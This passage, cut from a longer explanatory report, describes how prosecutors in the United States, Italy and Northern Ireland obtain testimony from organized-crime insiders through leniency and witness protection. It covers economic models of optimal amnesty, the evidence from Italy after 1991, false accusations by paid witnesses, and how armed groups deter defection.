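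Since the end of 2020, members of these groups have been able to leave on their own, without waiting for their leaders, and enter a government program. About 2,200 people have done so. Downing, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Recidivism Risks in the “Differential Assistance” Process for People Exiting Criminal Groups*, interviewed 50 of the first participants. Half had already been invited to join an armed group, usually with an offer of money, and seven of those 25 had been tempted. Nearly all wanted to finish the program. Some mentioned informally that they expected an amnesty when they did, although the law did not provide for one.

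## How do prosecutors buy testimony from inside organized crime?

Prosecutors want a mafioso to provide evidence that will hold up in court against the people above him. This is a narrower aim than the Colombian government's, which was mainly to get fighters to stop fighting.

### Why bosses are hard to convict

A mafia boss seldom commits the crimes he profits from. When he wants someone killed, he tells a captain, the captain finds a gunman, and the gunman may not know who gave the order. Nobody writes the order down, so police who catch the gunman can prove the murder but not who ordered it. Shopkeepers who pay protection money are afraid to testify, and members swear an oath of silence, which Italians call omertà.

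In the United States, the Organized Crime Control Act of 1970 made it easier to charge a boss. Its racketeering statute, known as RICO, made it a crime to run an organization through a pattern of offenses. Prosecutors still have to prove that the organization exists, and that a murder in one year and loan-sharking in another were both part of its activities. A member can explain the ranks, the rules and who answered to whom.

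Secret recordings can supply some of the evidence that prosecutors would otherwise need from insiders. John Gotti, who ran New York's Gambino family, won acquittals in 1987 and 1990, the first with the help of a bribed juror. The FBI then recorded him discussing murders in an apartment above his club. His underboss, Salvatore Gravano, heard what Gotti had said about him on the tapes and agreed to testify. A jury convicted Gotti in 1992. Because prosecutors had both the tapes and Gravano to explain them, nobody knows whether the tapes alone would have been enough.

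The 1970 act also lets prosecutors force a witness to talk. They can promise not to use his own words against him, and a judge can then jail him for up to 18 months if he still refuses. This threat doesn't work well on someone who fears his boss more than he fears 18 months in jail. Forcing a witness to talk also gives him no reason to mention crimes that prosecutors don't know to ask about.

### An American deal, step by step

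Suppose federal agents have arrested a mafia captain who could get 20 years. His lawyer tells prosecutors that the captain might cooperate. They won't offer terms until they hear what he knows, and he would be foolish to confess without some protection.

Prosecutors hear what a defendant can offer in a meeting called a proffer, or "queen for a day". They promise in writing not to use what he tells them as part of their main case against him, but they can follow up any leads he gives them. If he later goes to trial and tells a different story, they can also confront him with the first one. A defendant who talks and then fails to get a deal is worse off than if he had kept quiet. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of arrangement in 1995.

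If prosecutors believe an insider and need him, they make a plea agreement with him. He pleads guilty and promises to disclose everything, testify truthfully whenever they ask and commit no more crimes. In return, the prosecutors promise to ask for a lower sentence if he provides "substantial assistance", and they usually reserve the right to decide whether he has. The judge postpones sentencing until he has finished testifying, which can take years. Practice varies for crimes the prosecutors didn't know about. Prosecutors in Manhattan have traditionally made cooperators plead guilty to those too, while the federal sentencing guidelines let the two sides agree not to count such confessions when calculating the sentence.

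The witness then testifies in open court against people he has known for most of his life. Under a 1972 Supreme Court ruling, the defense is entitled to know what the government has promised him, and it will use those promises to argue that he is lying to please the prosecutors.

After the testimony, the prosecutors file their motion, which allows the judge to go below the normal range in the sentencing guidelines. A 1986 law also allows the judge to go below a minimum sentence set by Congress, but only if the government specifically requests it. The government can also ask for a reduction after sentencing, normally within a year.

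A cooperator can do little if prosecutors refuse to file a motion for a lower sentence. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that a judge may intervene only if the refusal rests on an unconstitutional motive, such as race or religion, or has no rational connection to a legitimate purpose. If the agreement promised a motion, courts often also ask whether the prosecutors acted in good faith.

The judge makes the final decision on the sentence, considering how useful and truthful the help was, how early it came, and how much danger it brought on the witness and his family. The sentence can be shorter or longer than the prosecutors ask for. Gravano admitted to a part in 19 murders under an agreement that capped his sentence at 20 years, and in 1994 the judge sentenced him to five years.

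Few defendants can expect a bargain like Gravano's, and a rough calculation shows why a shorter sentence may not be enough. Suppose the captain faces 20 years if convicted and has a 70 percent chance of conviction if he stays silent. His expected sentence is then 0.7 × 20 = 14 years. If he cooperates, he gets five years if prosecutors file a motion and the judge agrees, and 20 years otherwise. If the chance of the five-year sentence is p, his expected sentence is 20 − 15p years, which is less than 14 only when p is above 0.4.

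Cooperating also puts him in danger as a known informer. If he would accept ten more years in prison to avoid that danger, cooperating is as bad for him as serving 30 − 15p years. That is never below 14, so he stays silent even if he trusts the prosecutors completely. If protection reduces the danger to the equivalent of three years, he cooperates only if p exceeds 0.6. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the government needed a witness protection program before it could expect many mafiosi to talk.

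### Inside the Witness Security Program

Joseph Valachi, the first Mafia member to admit publicly that the organization existed, testified to a Senate committee in 1963, escorted by 200 marshals. Swissinfo's *When the state hides its criminal citizens* reports that he had a $100,000 bounty on his head and that officials kept him apart from other prisoners. He died of a heart attack in prison in 1971. That year, under the Organized Crime Control Act, the US Marshals Service, the police arm of the federal courts, began running the Witness Security Program, which could offer witnesses a life outside prison.

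A prosecutor applies on the witness's behalf, and officials at the Justice Department in Washington decide. They have to assess both the danger the witness faces and the danger he would pose to his new neighbors. After Marion Pruett testified about a murder in prison, the program moved him to New Mexico, and he went on to kill eight people, including his wife. A 1984 law now requires a written assessment of each adult's criminal record and psychological condition, and bars anyone whose danger to the public outweighs the value of the testimony. The government can also pay up to $50,000 to the estate of a person killed by a protected witness, according to *Fees and Expenses of Witnesses*, the department's 2027 budget request.

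Some witnesses need help only for a short time. A separate emergency program pays for transport, temporary housing and similar costs for up to 30 days.

A witness who gets into the full program signs an agreement, and so does every adult who goes with him. He promises to testify, obey the law, avoid being found, and disclose his debts and any custody orders. Protection does not release him from his obligations. In its fact sheet *Witness Security Program* (2007), the U.S. Marshals Service promises to work with local police and courts when a protected witness has to answer to them.

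A witness who still has a sentence to serve may first go to a protective prison unit. Swissinfo describes seven of these units, with room for about 100 witnesses in all. Inmates go by their initials and take lie-detector tests in case one of them has come to kill another inmate.

On release, the witness and his family typically get new names and matching documents. Swissinfo was told that witnesses choose from three places, usually small towns or suburbs. The government pays for the move, housing, medical care and help with finding a job, and it covers living expenses until he can support himself. Swissinfo puts this support at around $60,000 a year for the first few years. He may have to take unskilled work because his qualifications are in his old name. He also has to give up contact with friends and with relatives who stayed behind.

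Many people find that last rule the hardest to follow. Brenda Paz, a teenage member of the MS-13 gang, entered the program in March 2003 and moved to Kansas City. She soon got back in touch with the gang, whose members persuaded her that they had forgiven her. They murdered her that summer.

The marshals state that no participant who followed the security guidelines has been harmed under their active protection. This is reassuring about their competence, but it leaves out anyone who broke the rules or left the program, and Swissinfo reports that about 30 people were murdered after leaving. A better measure of safety would count everyone who ever joined, because the program predictably makes participants lonely, and loneliness can lead them to break the rules or leave.

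### How many witnesses, and how many offenders?

The program had protected about 19,300 people by October 2025, according to the U.S. Marshals Service's *Facts and Figures 2026* (2025). This total combines innocent witnesses, cooperating defendants and their dependent relatives, so it doesn't show what share were offenders.

About 95 percent of the witnesses are criminals, according to the usual estimate, which Swissinfo takes from a 2010 Rutgers University study. That figure excludes family members, who outnumbered witnesses 9,900 to 8,500 in an older Swissinfo count. If the estimate is right, criminal witnesses made up about 44 percent of the people protected, and most participants were relatives who may have done nothing wrong.

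The program seems to be taking in far fewer people than it used to. Its planners had expected about 30 a year, but Swissinfo's total of 18,400 averages 438 a year, which implies that the count was made around 2013. If both totals are right, the program has added only about 900 people since then, or roughly 75 a year.

Congress provided $39.1 million to protect witnesses in fiscal 2025 and $47.6 million in 2026, and the Department of Justice has requested the same amount for 2027. The request lists no staff under this heading, so the marshals' salaries evidently come from another budget. The department may also spend up to $35 million on secure communications and a computer network that stores protected witnesses' identities and locations. Like South Vietnam's files on its ralliers, that database would endanger the people listed in it if their enemies obtained it.

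An archived U.S. Marshals Service page, *Witness Security*, attributes an 89 percent conviction rate to protected witnesses. It gives no rate for similar cases without them, and prosecutors choose which cases to bring, so the figure doesn't show how much the witnesses' testimony helped.

### Buscetta and the Maxi Trial

Italy first offered leniency to terrorists, through laws of 1980 and 1982 that reduced the sentences of members of the Red Brigades and similar groups who broke with them and helped the police. In *The protection of witnesses and collaborators of justice* (2005), Piero Luigi Vigna, then Italy's national anti-Mafia prosecutor, explains why parliament did not do the same for mafiosi. He recalls a widespread belief that terrorists might repent because they had lost faith in armed struggle, but that mafiosi had no comparable cause to lose faith in. Many people also feared that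 mafiosi would use the laws to settle their own conflicts.

Tommaso Buscetta began to change this in 1984. He belonged to Cosa Nostra, the Sicilian Mafia, and was on the losing side of a war in which a faction led by men from Corleone had killed two of his sons. Brazil extradited him to Italy that July, and he started talking to Giovanni Falcone, an investigating magistrate in Palermo.

Investigators already knew a great deal about individual Sicilian gangs. Buscetta told Falcone that the gangs formed one organization, with families grouped into districts and a commission of district heads at the top. He said the commission had to approve important murders. If that was true, its members shared the guilt for killings they hadn't carried out themselves, and prosecutors had a way to charge them.

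Magistrates used Buscetta's account, other informants' evidence, and bank records to bring hundreds of people to trial together. The Maxi Trial ran from February 1986 to December 1987 in a fortified courtroom built next to Palermo's prison. The court convicted more than 330 of roughly 470 defendants and sentenced 19 of them to life. In January 1992 Italy's highest criminal court upheld most of the verdict and accepted his description of the commission.

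Italy had no law under which it could reward or protect Tommaso Buscetta, the key witness in its largest mafia trial. The United States did, and American prosecutors wanted his evidence against heroin traffickers in New York. He went into American protection, returned to Palermo to testify, and lived in the United States under a new identity until his death in 2000.

### The Italian laws of 1991 and 2001

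Italy's parliament passed a law in March 1991 that combined rewards for mafia collaborators with a protection program for them and their relatives, according to the country's children's ombudsman, the Autorità garante per l'infanzia e l'adolescenza (2025). A related decree that May reduced collaborators' life terms to 12 to 20 years and their other sentences by a third to a half.

After Cosa Nostra murdered Falcone and his colleague Paolo Borsellino in 1992, the number of collaborators grew quickly, and by December 1996 the state was protecting 1,214 of them. According to Vigna, the system was overloaded partly because it offered the full program even to people who had modest evidence and were in little danger. Collaborators were also suspected of coordinating their stories, or of claiming to remember new crimes when they wanted a better deal.

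A 2001 reform tried to fix both problems. A collaborator now has 180 days from the time he agrees to cooperate to give a full account, which prosecutors or police record on tape. He has to describe every serious crime he knows about, help identify the people responsible, and declare that he knows of no other particularly serious crimes. Prosecutors generally can't use what he tells them or the police after the deadline as evidence against anyone else. Until he has finished, a collaborator in prison may not write to or meet other collaborators.

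A cooperating witness in Italy also has to list all his property, including what he holds in other people's names, and hand over what came from crime. Some of what he surrenders pays for witness protection and victim compensation. American agreements often require forfeiture too, but in Italy a witness who hides assets can lose his protection.

The reform also requires a collaborator to serve at least a quarter of his sentence, or ten years if he got life, before he can receive benefits such as house arrest or early release on special terms. It separated sentence reductions from protection, so a collaborator who is in no danger can get a shorter sentence without being relocated.

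In 1984 Buscetta refused to tell Falcone about the Mafia's links to national politicians. He talked about them only after Falcone's murder eight years later, which would have been far too late under the 2001 rule. The deadline makes it harder for a witness to invent memories as he goes along, but he may need more than six months to trust the state with the most dangerous things he knows.

### Collaborators under protection today

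At the end of 2024, Italy was protecting 707 collaborators and 2,134 of their relatives, according to the interior ministry's report to parliament, *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione* (2025). It was also protecting 54 innocent witnesses, whom Italian law has treated separately from collaborators since 2001, and 195 of their relatives. The protected population has shrunk considerably since the 1990s.

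| End of year | Collaborators | Innocent witnesses | Relatives of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,214 | 59 | 5,747 |
| 2000 | 1,110 | 61 | 4,003 |
| 2004 | 970 | 71 | 3,278 |
| 2024 | 707 | 54 | 2,329 |

The largest group of collaborators in 2024, 217 people, had belonged to or testified about the Camorra, the mafia of Naples and its region. Puglian groups accounted for 156, Cosa Nostra for 143 and the 'Ndrangheta of Calabria for 126. Only 28 collaborators were women, and 861 of the collaborators' relatives were 18 or younger.

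These totals cover people under protection on a single date, so they can't be compared directly with the American figure, which includes everyone protected since 1971. They also don't show how many mafiosi are deciding to talk. During 2024 the authorities provisionally admitted 71 collaborators and ended protection for 207, so departures explain most of the recent fall. They removed 48 of the 207 for breaking their commitments.

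Italy spent about €52 million on collaborators and their families in 2024, or roughly €18,000 for each person protected at the end of the year. The largest items were monthly allowances and rent. Collaborators also have to keep appearing in court. They made 4,674 appearances that year, nearly 60 percent of them by video link.

Italy grants new identities much less often than the United States does. People in the program usually get temporary documents in a cover name, which they give back when they leave. A permanent name change is an exceptional measure, and officials authorized only 17 in 2024. The Interior Ministry now wants to offer permanent changes to nearly anyone who completes the program without serious violations, partly because linked public databases have made the old rules outdated.

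Protection is supposed to end with a return to ordinary life. The state can pay a departing collaborator a lump sum worth up to five years of his monthly allowance if he has a credible plan for the money, or two years' worth if he doesn't. But only 14 collaborators found work in 2024. Vigna noted two decades earlier that few collaborators had ever held a legal job, and that many preferred to live on state support.

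### Who makes the promise, and who can break it?

In the United States, the Justice Department controls most of what a cooperator wants. Its prosecutors decide whether to ask for a lower sentence, and its officials decide whether to provide protection. Italy divides these powers. Prosecutors propose a collaborator for protection, and a Central Commission at the interior ministry decides. Vigna described the commission as consisting of a government undersecretary, two judges and five officials with no part in the case. A separate police service carries out the decision. Because Italian prosecutors must bring charges when they have the evidence, the trial court grants the reward, within limits set by law.

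| | United States | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower sentence | Judge decides, normally after a prosecutor's motion | Court decides, within a legal range |
| Protection | Justice Department | Central Commission |
| What the witness gives first | Proffer, guilty plea and usually testimony | Full account within 180 days and a list of assets |
| Minimum time in prison | None, if the prosecutor asks the judge to go below the legal minimum | A quarter of the sentence, or ten years of a life term, before special benefits |
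| Appeal against losing protection | Courts may not review it | Administrative courts can overturn it |

The American cooperator takes the larger risk. He usually pleads guilty and testifies before he knows his sentence, and by the time he learns it, he can't take back what he has revealed. His main safeguard is that prosecutors need future defendants to trust them. Defense lawyers deal with the same offices for years and would soon warn their clients about an office that broke its promises. This probably protects him more than his right to complain to a judge does, but it protects him less well if he is the last witness a prosecutor needs or is no longer useful.

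A witness can also lose the benefits of the deal through misconduct. An American cooperator who lies or commits new crimes can forfeit the promised motion for a lower sentence and face prosecution on the charges prosecutors had agreed not to pursue. In Italy, the commission that grants protection can withdraw it, and prosecutors can reopen the judgment that gave him a lower sentence.

Collaborators in Italy have more ways to enforce the state's promises. In 2024 the regional administrative court in Rome issued 60 final rulings on challenges to the commission's decisions, and it ruled against the commission in 15. It also stopped the commission from requiring collaborators who owed taxes to agree to a repayment plan before they received the lump sum. Under a policy change the commission made in June 2025, the protection service must warn people when they enter the program that the tax agency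 can seize the money when they leave.

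## Do leniency and witness protection reduce crime, and can bought testimony be trusted?

Shorter sentences persuade mafiosi to testify against their bosses, but they also make crime less risky for the people who carry it out, so leniency could in principle increase crime. *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino et al., 2013) models this trade-off mathematically and tests the model's predictions on Italian data.

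### A boss, a subordinate and an amnesty

In the model, a boss plans a crime and a subordinate commits it. Before either acts, the state announces what share of the subordinate's sentence it will forgive if he testifies. The boss then learns how much the crime would bring in and decides whether to go ahead. If he does, he has to pay the subordinate enough to make up for the risk of punishment. The police may open an investigation, and the subordinate then decides whether to talk.

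He only finds out at that point how much he dreads a trial. This dread varies from person to person and could reflect fear of prison, worry about his children or anger at his partners. If he testifies, he serves a reduced sentence and suffers the organization's revenge. If he keeps quiet, he faces the trial and may get the full sentence.

Let a be the share of his sentence that the state forgives, s the full sentence, q the chance of conviction if he keeps quiet, r the harm he expects from revenge, and x the cost to him of facing a trial. Measure all the costs in years of prison. He testifies when

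(1 − a)s + r < qs + x

which is the same as

x > (1 − a − q)s + r

A larger amnesty, a higher chance of conviction and better protection all lower the right side, so more subordinates talk.

The boss faces a sentence of B years. His chance of conviction is b if the subordinate keeps quiet and t if he testifies, so testimony adds (t − b)B years to the boss's expected sentence. Acconcia and colleagues call this the "bright side" of leniency. The "dark side" is that a recruit knows he may later be able to trade evidence for a lighter sentence, which makes the job less risky and lets the boss pay him less. Leniency deters the boss when

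(share who talk) × (t − b)B > average saving on pay

In the model, a small enough amnesty always passes this test. It persuades only the people who dread a trial most, and they are nearly indifferent between talking and keeping quiet. The deal is therefore worth almost nothing to them in advance and saves the boss almost nothing on pay, but it raises his risk of prison. A larger amnesty brings in more witnesses but also gives more to everyone who would have talked for less. The best amnesty is the one at which the benefit of extra testimony just offsets the harm from that added generosity.

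Suppose the police always investigate. The subordinate's full sentence is 10 years, and he has a 60 percent chance of getting it if he keeps quiet. Revenge would be as bad for him as six years in prison, and facing a trial would be as bad as anywhere from zero to ten years, with every value equally likely. The boss faces 20 years, and testimony raises his chance of conviction from 10 to 50 percent. The losses in the table are measured in years of prison, and the boss commits the crime only if it is worth more to him than the total.

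| Share of sentence forgiven | Subordinates who talk | Boss's expected sentence | Pay he owes | Total cost to the boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.0 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| 40% | 40% | 5.2 | 10.2 | 15.4 |
| 80% | 80% | 8.4 | 7.8 | 16.2 |
| 100% | 100% | 10.0 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| 140% | 100% | 10.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |

Forgiving 80 percent of the sentence deters the most crime. The last row shows a full pardon plus a reward worth another four years. Everyone would have talked for the pardon alone, so the reward only makes the subordinate's job more attractive. As a result, the boss ends up better off than if the state had offered nothing.

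Better protection lets the state get testimony with less leniency. If protection reduces the harm from revenge from six years to two, the state can get the same testimony by forgiving only 40 percent of the sentence. If the harm is instead as bad as 12 years, the state has to offer the equivalent of 140 percent of the sentence, so a reward on top of full amnesty, which was wasteful in the table, becomes the best policy. Leniency also achieves less when the testimony is weak. If testimony raises the boss's chance of conviction only to 30 percent, the best amnesty falls to 40 percent and the total burden on the boss is 13.8 years, barely more than with no leniency.

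Acconcia and colleagues also predict that the state should be more generous where officials are corrupt, since bosses there are harder to convict without an insider. This relies on their assumption that a corrupt official can't save the boss once someone has testified. They acknowledge that leniency works less well if corrupt officials help the organization find and punish witnesses.

### Who should get the deal?

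When the model is extended to two subordinates, each worries that the other will talk, so the state can usually offer both less. But if their evidence is much stronger together than apart, the state has to offer more, because it wants both to testify.

Subordinates also differ in how much they know. Piccolo and Immordino, in *Organised Crime, Insider Information and Optimal Leniency*, assume that the state can't tell in advance who knows what and has to offer everyone the same amnesty. A witness with strong evidence is in less danger than one with weak evidence, because his boss will probably go to prison and find it harder to take revenge. He would therefore have talked in exchange for less leniency, and the chance of getting more than he needed makes it cheaper for the boss to recruit people. The state does best by setting an amnesty that some people with useful information will turn down.

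If revenge against informants is severe enough, the amnesty needed to get anyone to talk can be so large that the state is better off with no leniency program. Piccolo and Immordino conclude that witness protection may have to come before leniency. Refusing leniency until then could be hard to defend after a murder that a rejected informant might have helped to solve. Their argument also assumes that witnesses can't make up evidence, but real witnesses sometimes do.

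Leniency may also change how criminals organize. *Optimal Leniency and the Organization Design of Group Delinquency*, a later paper by Immordino, Piccolo and Roberti, models criminals who can choose between a hierarchy and a partnership of equals. In the model, when subordinates know a lot about their bosses, the best policy mainly targets hierarchies and lets partnerships multiply.

### What happened in Italy after 1991

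Acconcia and colleagues first looked at murders. Police learn about nearly all murders, so a fall in the count is probably real. Counts of most other crimes are poor evidence of deterrence, because a program that gets more people to talk also uncovers more crime. Mafia murders rose during the 1980s and reached 719 in 1991, about half the number of other intentional murders in Italy. By 2007 they had fallen to 119, about a fifth of the number of other murders. The fall began after the leniency law passed, and the four provinces with the most mafia murders followed a similar pattern. Other murders in regions with little mafia activity did not drop in the same way, and bank robberies increased during the 1990s.

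The timing is suggestive, but a lot else changed in those years. The state also increased penalties for mafiosi in 1991. After the murders of Falcone and Borsellino in 1992, the government sent soldiers to Sicily and held imprisoned bosses in near isolation. The police captured Totò Riina, the head of Cosa Nostra, in January 1993. Any of these could have reduced killings. A mafia may also kill less because it has settled its disputes and wants to make money without attracting the police.

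Acconcia and colleagues doubt that the end of a mafia war explains the fall in murders, because separate wars would have had to end at the same time in all four provinces. But one of the four is Reggio Calabria, where a war between 'Ndrangheta clans did end in 1991, after killing hundreds of people. They also say the program worked poorly in Calabria because family ties hold the 'Ndrangheta together. If so, leniency can hardly explain much of the fall there.

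They next compared prosecutions for two similar offenses: membership of a mafia, which qualified for leniency under the 1991 law, and membership of an ordinary criminal group, which did not. For each offense, they divided prosecutions by the cases police reported. Collaborators speak to prosecutors, so their information should raise this ratio. The national ratio for mafia membership jumped in 1992 and later reached about 2, while the ratio for ordinary groups stayed near 1. In the four regions with the strongest mafias, the mafia ratio rose by 0.116 a year from 1993 to 2005, four times as fast as the ratio for ordinary groups. The mafia ratio showed no significant trend in the rest of Italy.

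Faster work by prosecutors doesn't seem to explain the increase. *Accomplice-Witnesses and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the study, reports that the share of mafia cases prosecutors completed each year fell from 46 percent in 1997 to 38 percent in 2007. But the provincial figures begin two years after the law, so they can't show whether the trend had already started. Italy also created specialized anti-mafia prosecutors' offices in the early 1990s, which could have increased mafia prosecutions even without the law. Acconcia and colleagues also raise the possibility that the law passed when many mafiosi were already ready to defect.

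If subordinates' testimony brings down their superiors, mafias with more collaborators should also lose more bosses. From 1995 to 2005, the Camorra had the fewest collaborators relative to the number of people prosecuted, and the fewest bosses arrested. Cosa Nostra came next on both measures, and the 'Ndrangheta had the most. Three organizations are too few to establish a pattern. The 'Ndrangheta's rank is also odd, since its members were supposed to be the least willing to talk. It had only 101 of the 833 collaborators under protection in 2008, but evidently more than the other two relative to the number of its members prosecuted.

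The most careful test examines whether fewer defendants collaborate where staying silent gives them a better chance of acquittal, as the model predicts. Acconcia and colleagues compared acquittal rates in mafia trials with the number of new collaborators in each judicial district from 2000 to 2007, allowing for lasting differences between districts and for national changes from year to year. In the ten districts with the strongest mafias, a rise of ten percentage points in the acquittal rate was associated with about 0.9 fewer collaborators a year. The estimate for all 17 districts was much smaller and not statistically significant.

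Causation could also run the other way, since a good collaborator reduces acquittals. The study therefore used earlier bribery convictions of public officials to predict changes in the acquittal rate. This raised the estimated drop in collaborators to about 2.6. But that estimate comes from only 70 observations, and the method is unreliable when the predictors are weak, as these may be. The result still fits what defense lawyers would expect, since a client who thinks he will be acquitted has little reason to confess.

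Together, the tests are fairly good evidence that insiders helped Italy prosecute more mafiosi. The evidence that leniency reduced mafia crime is weaker, because it depends mainly on the fall in murders.

Price-fixing cartels offer a comparison, because many countries let the first member to confess escape punishment. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied 20 years of American cases, spanning the introduction of a more generous policy in 1993, and found a pattern consistent with better detection and deterrence. Nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden, so he had to infer how many formed from the ones the government caught. Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law's *Catch Em If You Can* (2025) reports that leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2021, which could mean fewer cartels or fewer confessions. Allen & Overy's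 *Immunity and leniency pipeline continues general decline* cites a European Commission official who said that applications there rose for a third year running in 2023. Success against cartels is only limited evidence that leniency works against mafias, because cartel members are usually companies of similar standing that can't murder whoever confesses first.

### The supergrass trials

A witness who can shorten his sentence by accusing people has a reason to accuse innocent ones. Economists who model leniency usually count a conviction as a success, but it is one only if the defendant is guilty.

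Northern Ireland relied heavily on such witnesses in the early 1980s. The police persuaded about 25 members of republican and loyalist paramilitary groups to inform on their comrades in exchange for immunity or a shorter sentence, and often a new life abroad. The supergrasses, as newspapers called them, named several hundred suspects, though many informers withdrew their evidence before trial. A single judge heard each case without a jury. He had to remind himself of the danger of convicting on an accomplice's word alone, but he could still do so.

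Christopher Black, a member of the Provisional IRA, received immunity and testified against 38 people. In August 1983 the judge convicted 35 of them, some with no significant evidence beyond Black's word. In July 1986 the Court of Appeal quashed 18 of the convictions. It had already freed 14 men convicted on the evidence of a loyalist, Joseph Bennett. That December it quashed the convictions of 24 people accused by Harry Kirkpatrick, of the Irish National Liberation Army. In a trial that relied on Raymond Gilmour's testimony, another judge did not believe him and acquitted all 35 defendants. Prosecutors then largely stopped using such witnesses.

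The appeal judges quashed the convictions because the evidence was not good enough to imprison anyone. That doesn't prove the witnesses lied, and some of the people they freed may have been guilty. But critics had reason to see the trials as a form of internment, since many defendants spent years in jail before a court rejected the case against them.

A 2005 law formalized these deals and made them more transparent across most of the United Kingdom. A cooperating offender now normally has to sign a written agreement, admit his own crimes and risk a longer sentence if he breaks his promises. Two brothers, David and Robert Stewart, made agreements under the law and testified about the loyalist Ulster Volunteer Force. They received minimum terms of three years instead of 22 for their part in a murder. In February 2012, the judge found their evidence unreliable and acquitted 12 of the 13 defendants.

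### False accusations in Italy

In 1983, Italian police arrested Enzo Tortora, a popular television presenter, after members of the Camorra accused him of dealing drugs for them. More prisoners then came forward with similar stories. A court sentenced him to ten years in 1985, but an appeal court cleared him completely the next year. The number of accusers had made the case look strong, although prisoners could have picked up the story from newspapers or from one another.

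The false testimony about Borsellino's murder did even more damage. Vincenzo Scarantino, a petty criminal from Palermo, claimed to have helped prepare the car bomb and named other men. He withdrew his story more than once, but courts still relied on it to sentence seven people to life in prison for a bombing they had no part in. In 2008 Gaspare Spatuzza, a Cosa Nostra killer, began cooperating and admitted that he had stolen the car himself. The seven men were free by the end of 2011, and a court formally cleared them in 2017.

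Another court concluded in 2017 that investigators had induced Scarantino to lie. Some details of his story were correct, probably because someone had told him what to say. Police under pressure to solve a terrible crime may want a confession as badly as a prisoner wants a deal, and testimony they have coached will fit the evidence they already have. Another collaborator exposed the lie, which is a reason to use several independent insiders.

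Nobody knows how often bought testimony is false. A 2004 review of American death-row exonerations by Northwestern University's Center on Wrongful Convictions found that 51 of 111 cases involved witnesses with an incentive to lie. Many of them were prisoners who claimed to have heard a cellmate confess, a story that is easier to invent than an account of years of shared crime. Exonerations include only convictions already known to be wrong, so they can't show what share of all such testimony is false.

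### Corroboration, disclosure and deadlines

Italian courts may not convict on an accomplice's word alone. They need supporting evidence, which can include a second collaborator's account if it is independent. American federal law has no such requirement, but some states do, including New York.

A corroboration rule would have prevented many of the convictions based on supergrass evidence. But it helps a boss who gives orders in private to one person at a time, because a truthful witness may have nothing to back up their account. If prosecutors then need two insiders, the two-subordinate model implies they must offer more leniency to get both. The rule can also fail when the supporting evidence isn't really independent, as Tortora's case showed.

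American prosecutors must disclose a witness's deal to the defense, but jurors who learn of the deal might not discount the testimony. In an experiment by Jeffrey Neuschatz and colleagues (2008), mock jurors were about as likely to convict whether or not they knew that the witness had an incentive to testify. Professional judges may do better, although the judges in Northern Ireland knew about the supergrasses' deals and still convicted. Disclosure is most useful when it gives the defense something specific to investigate, such as earlier statements that contradict the testimony.

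Italy's 180-day deadline can penalize witnesses who give true information late. In 2010 officials refused Spatuzza full protection because he had made some of his statements after the deadline, even though he had already exposed the Scarantino affair. An administrative court later overruled them. Acconcia and colleagues found no statistically significant break in the prosecution trend after the 2001 reform, which introduced the deadline. This is mildly reassuring about the deadline's drawbacks, but their data cover only four years after the reform, and the prosecution trend does not measure wrongful convictions.

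### Protected witnesses who return to crime

Releasing murderers early can endanger their new neighbors. American officials have long said that about 17 percent of protected witnesses who have criminal records are arrested and charged again. About two-thirds of people released from American state prisons are arrested within three years. The gap doesn't show how much protection itself reduces crime, because the program screens its witnesses and some of them are older than most prisoners. The 17 percent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how long officials followed each witness.

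Salvatore Gravano, the witness against John Gotti, left witness protection in the mid-1990s and lived openly in Arizona. Police arrested him there in 2000 for running an ecstasy ring with members of his family, and he received a 20-year sentence, four times as long as his sentence under the Gotti deal. Balduccio Di Maggio, who had helped the Italian police find Riina, returned to his home area while under state protection and organized killings of his old enemies until police arrested him in 1997. His case supported the old fear that mafiosi would use the state's help against their rivals.

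Cases like these are rare among thousands of witnesses, but the harm to victims doesn't appear in any program's budget. Such cases also give defense lawyers an easy way to discredit honest collaborators.

### Giovanni Brusca goes free

Giovanni Brusca set off the bomb that killed Falcone, his wife and three police officers in May 1992. He also ordered the murder of Giuseppe Di Matteo, the teenage son of a collaborator, after holding him captive for more than two years. After his arrest in 1996 he confessed to more than 100 murders and offered to cooperate. Prosecutors distrusted him at first because he had mixed lies with the truth, and he gained full status as a collaborator only in 2000.

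Brusca left prison on May 31, 2021, after 25 years, and spent the next four years under supervision. Politicians across the parties expressed dismay, and the widow of one of the police officers said she was outraged. Maria Falcone, Giovanni Falcone's sister, said the news pained her but that her brother had wanted this law and Italy had to respect it.

She had a good argument. Brusca had already given his evidence, so keeping him in prison would have brought the state no more information, and other mafiosi would have learned that its promises depended on public opinion. This doesn't settle whether the original bargain was fair to the families. Italy could require longer terms for the worst killers, but only for future collaborators, and fewer of them might then talk. In the model, better protection for collaborators could make up some of that loss.

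### The evidence since 2005

Nicholas Fyfe and James Sheptycki reviewed witness cooperation and protection around the world for the British Home Office in *Facilitating Witness Co-operation in Organised Crime Investigations* (2005). They found that the evidence on cost and effectiveness was very weak. Practitioners often described insiders as essential, but few governments had checked what their spending achieved.

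The main addition since then has been economic research on Italy, which gives clearer reasons why leniency might fail and some statistical evidence that it helps prosecutors. But *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2014), the journal version of the Italian study, still described the evidence on how these programs perform as quite limited. No published study seems to have compared similar mafia cases with and without a protected insider, or followed a full group of protected witnesses for the rest of their lives.

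The costs are now better documented. In 2024, Italy spent about €11,000 on collaborators and their families for each time a collaborator appeared in court. Nobody has worked out how many of the people convicted with collaborators' help could have been convicted without it, or what that would have cost.

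## How do armed groups and mafias stop their members from leaving?

Armed groups and mafias keep their members mainly by making it dangerous to leave. They execute deserters, murder their relatives and attack the places where they surrender. Some also recruit within families, or tell each member so little that he has no information to trade. In the leaving condition, violence raises D, the harm a defector suffers if the state fails him, and each successful attack lowers p, his estimate of the chance that the state will protect him. But violence can also push members to leave when they stop feeling safe inside the group too.

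### Executions and purges

The FARC punished desertion with death. Commanders put captured deserters before a "war council", where the rest of the unit could vote on the sentence. Former child fighters told Human Rights Watch in the early 2000s that commanders had ordered children to carry out some executions. Nobody has a reliable count of the executions, because many of the dead lie in unmarked graves and the people who gave the orders have reason to avoid giving details. The threat kept people in the group, as many deserters later said.

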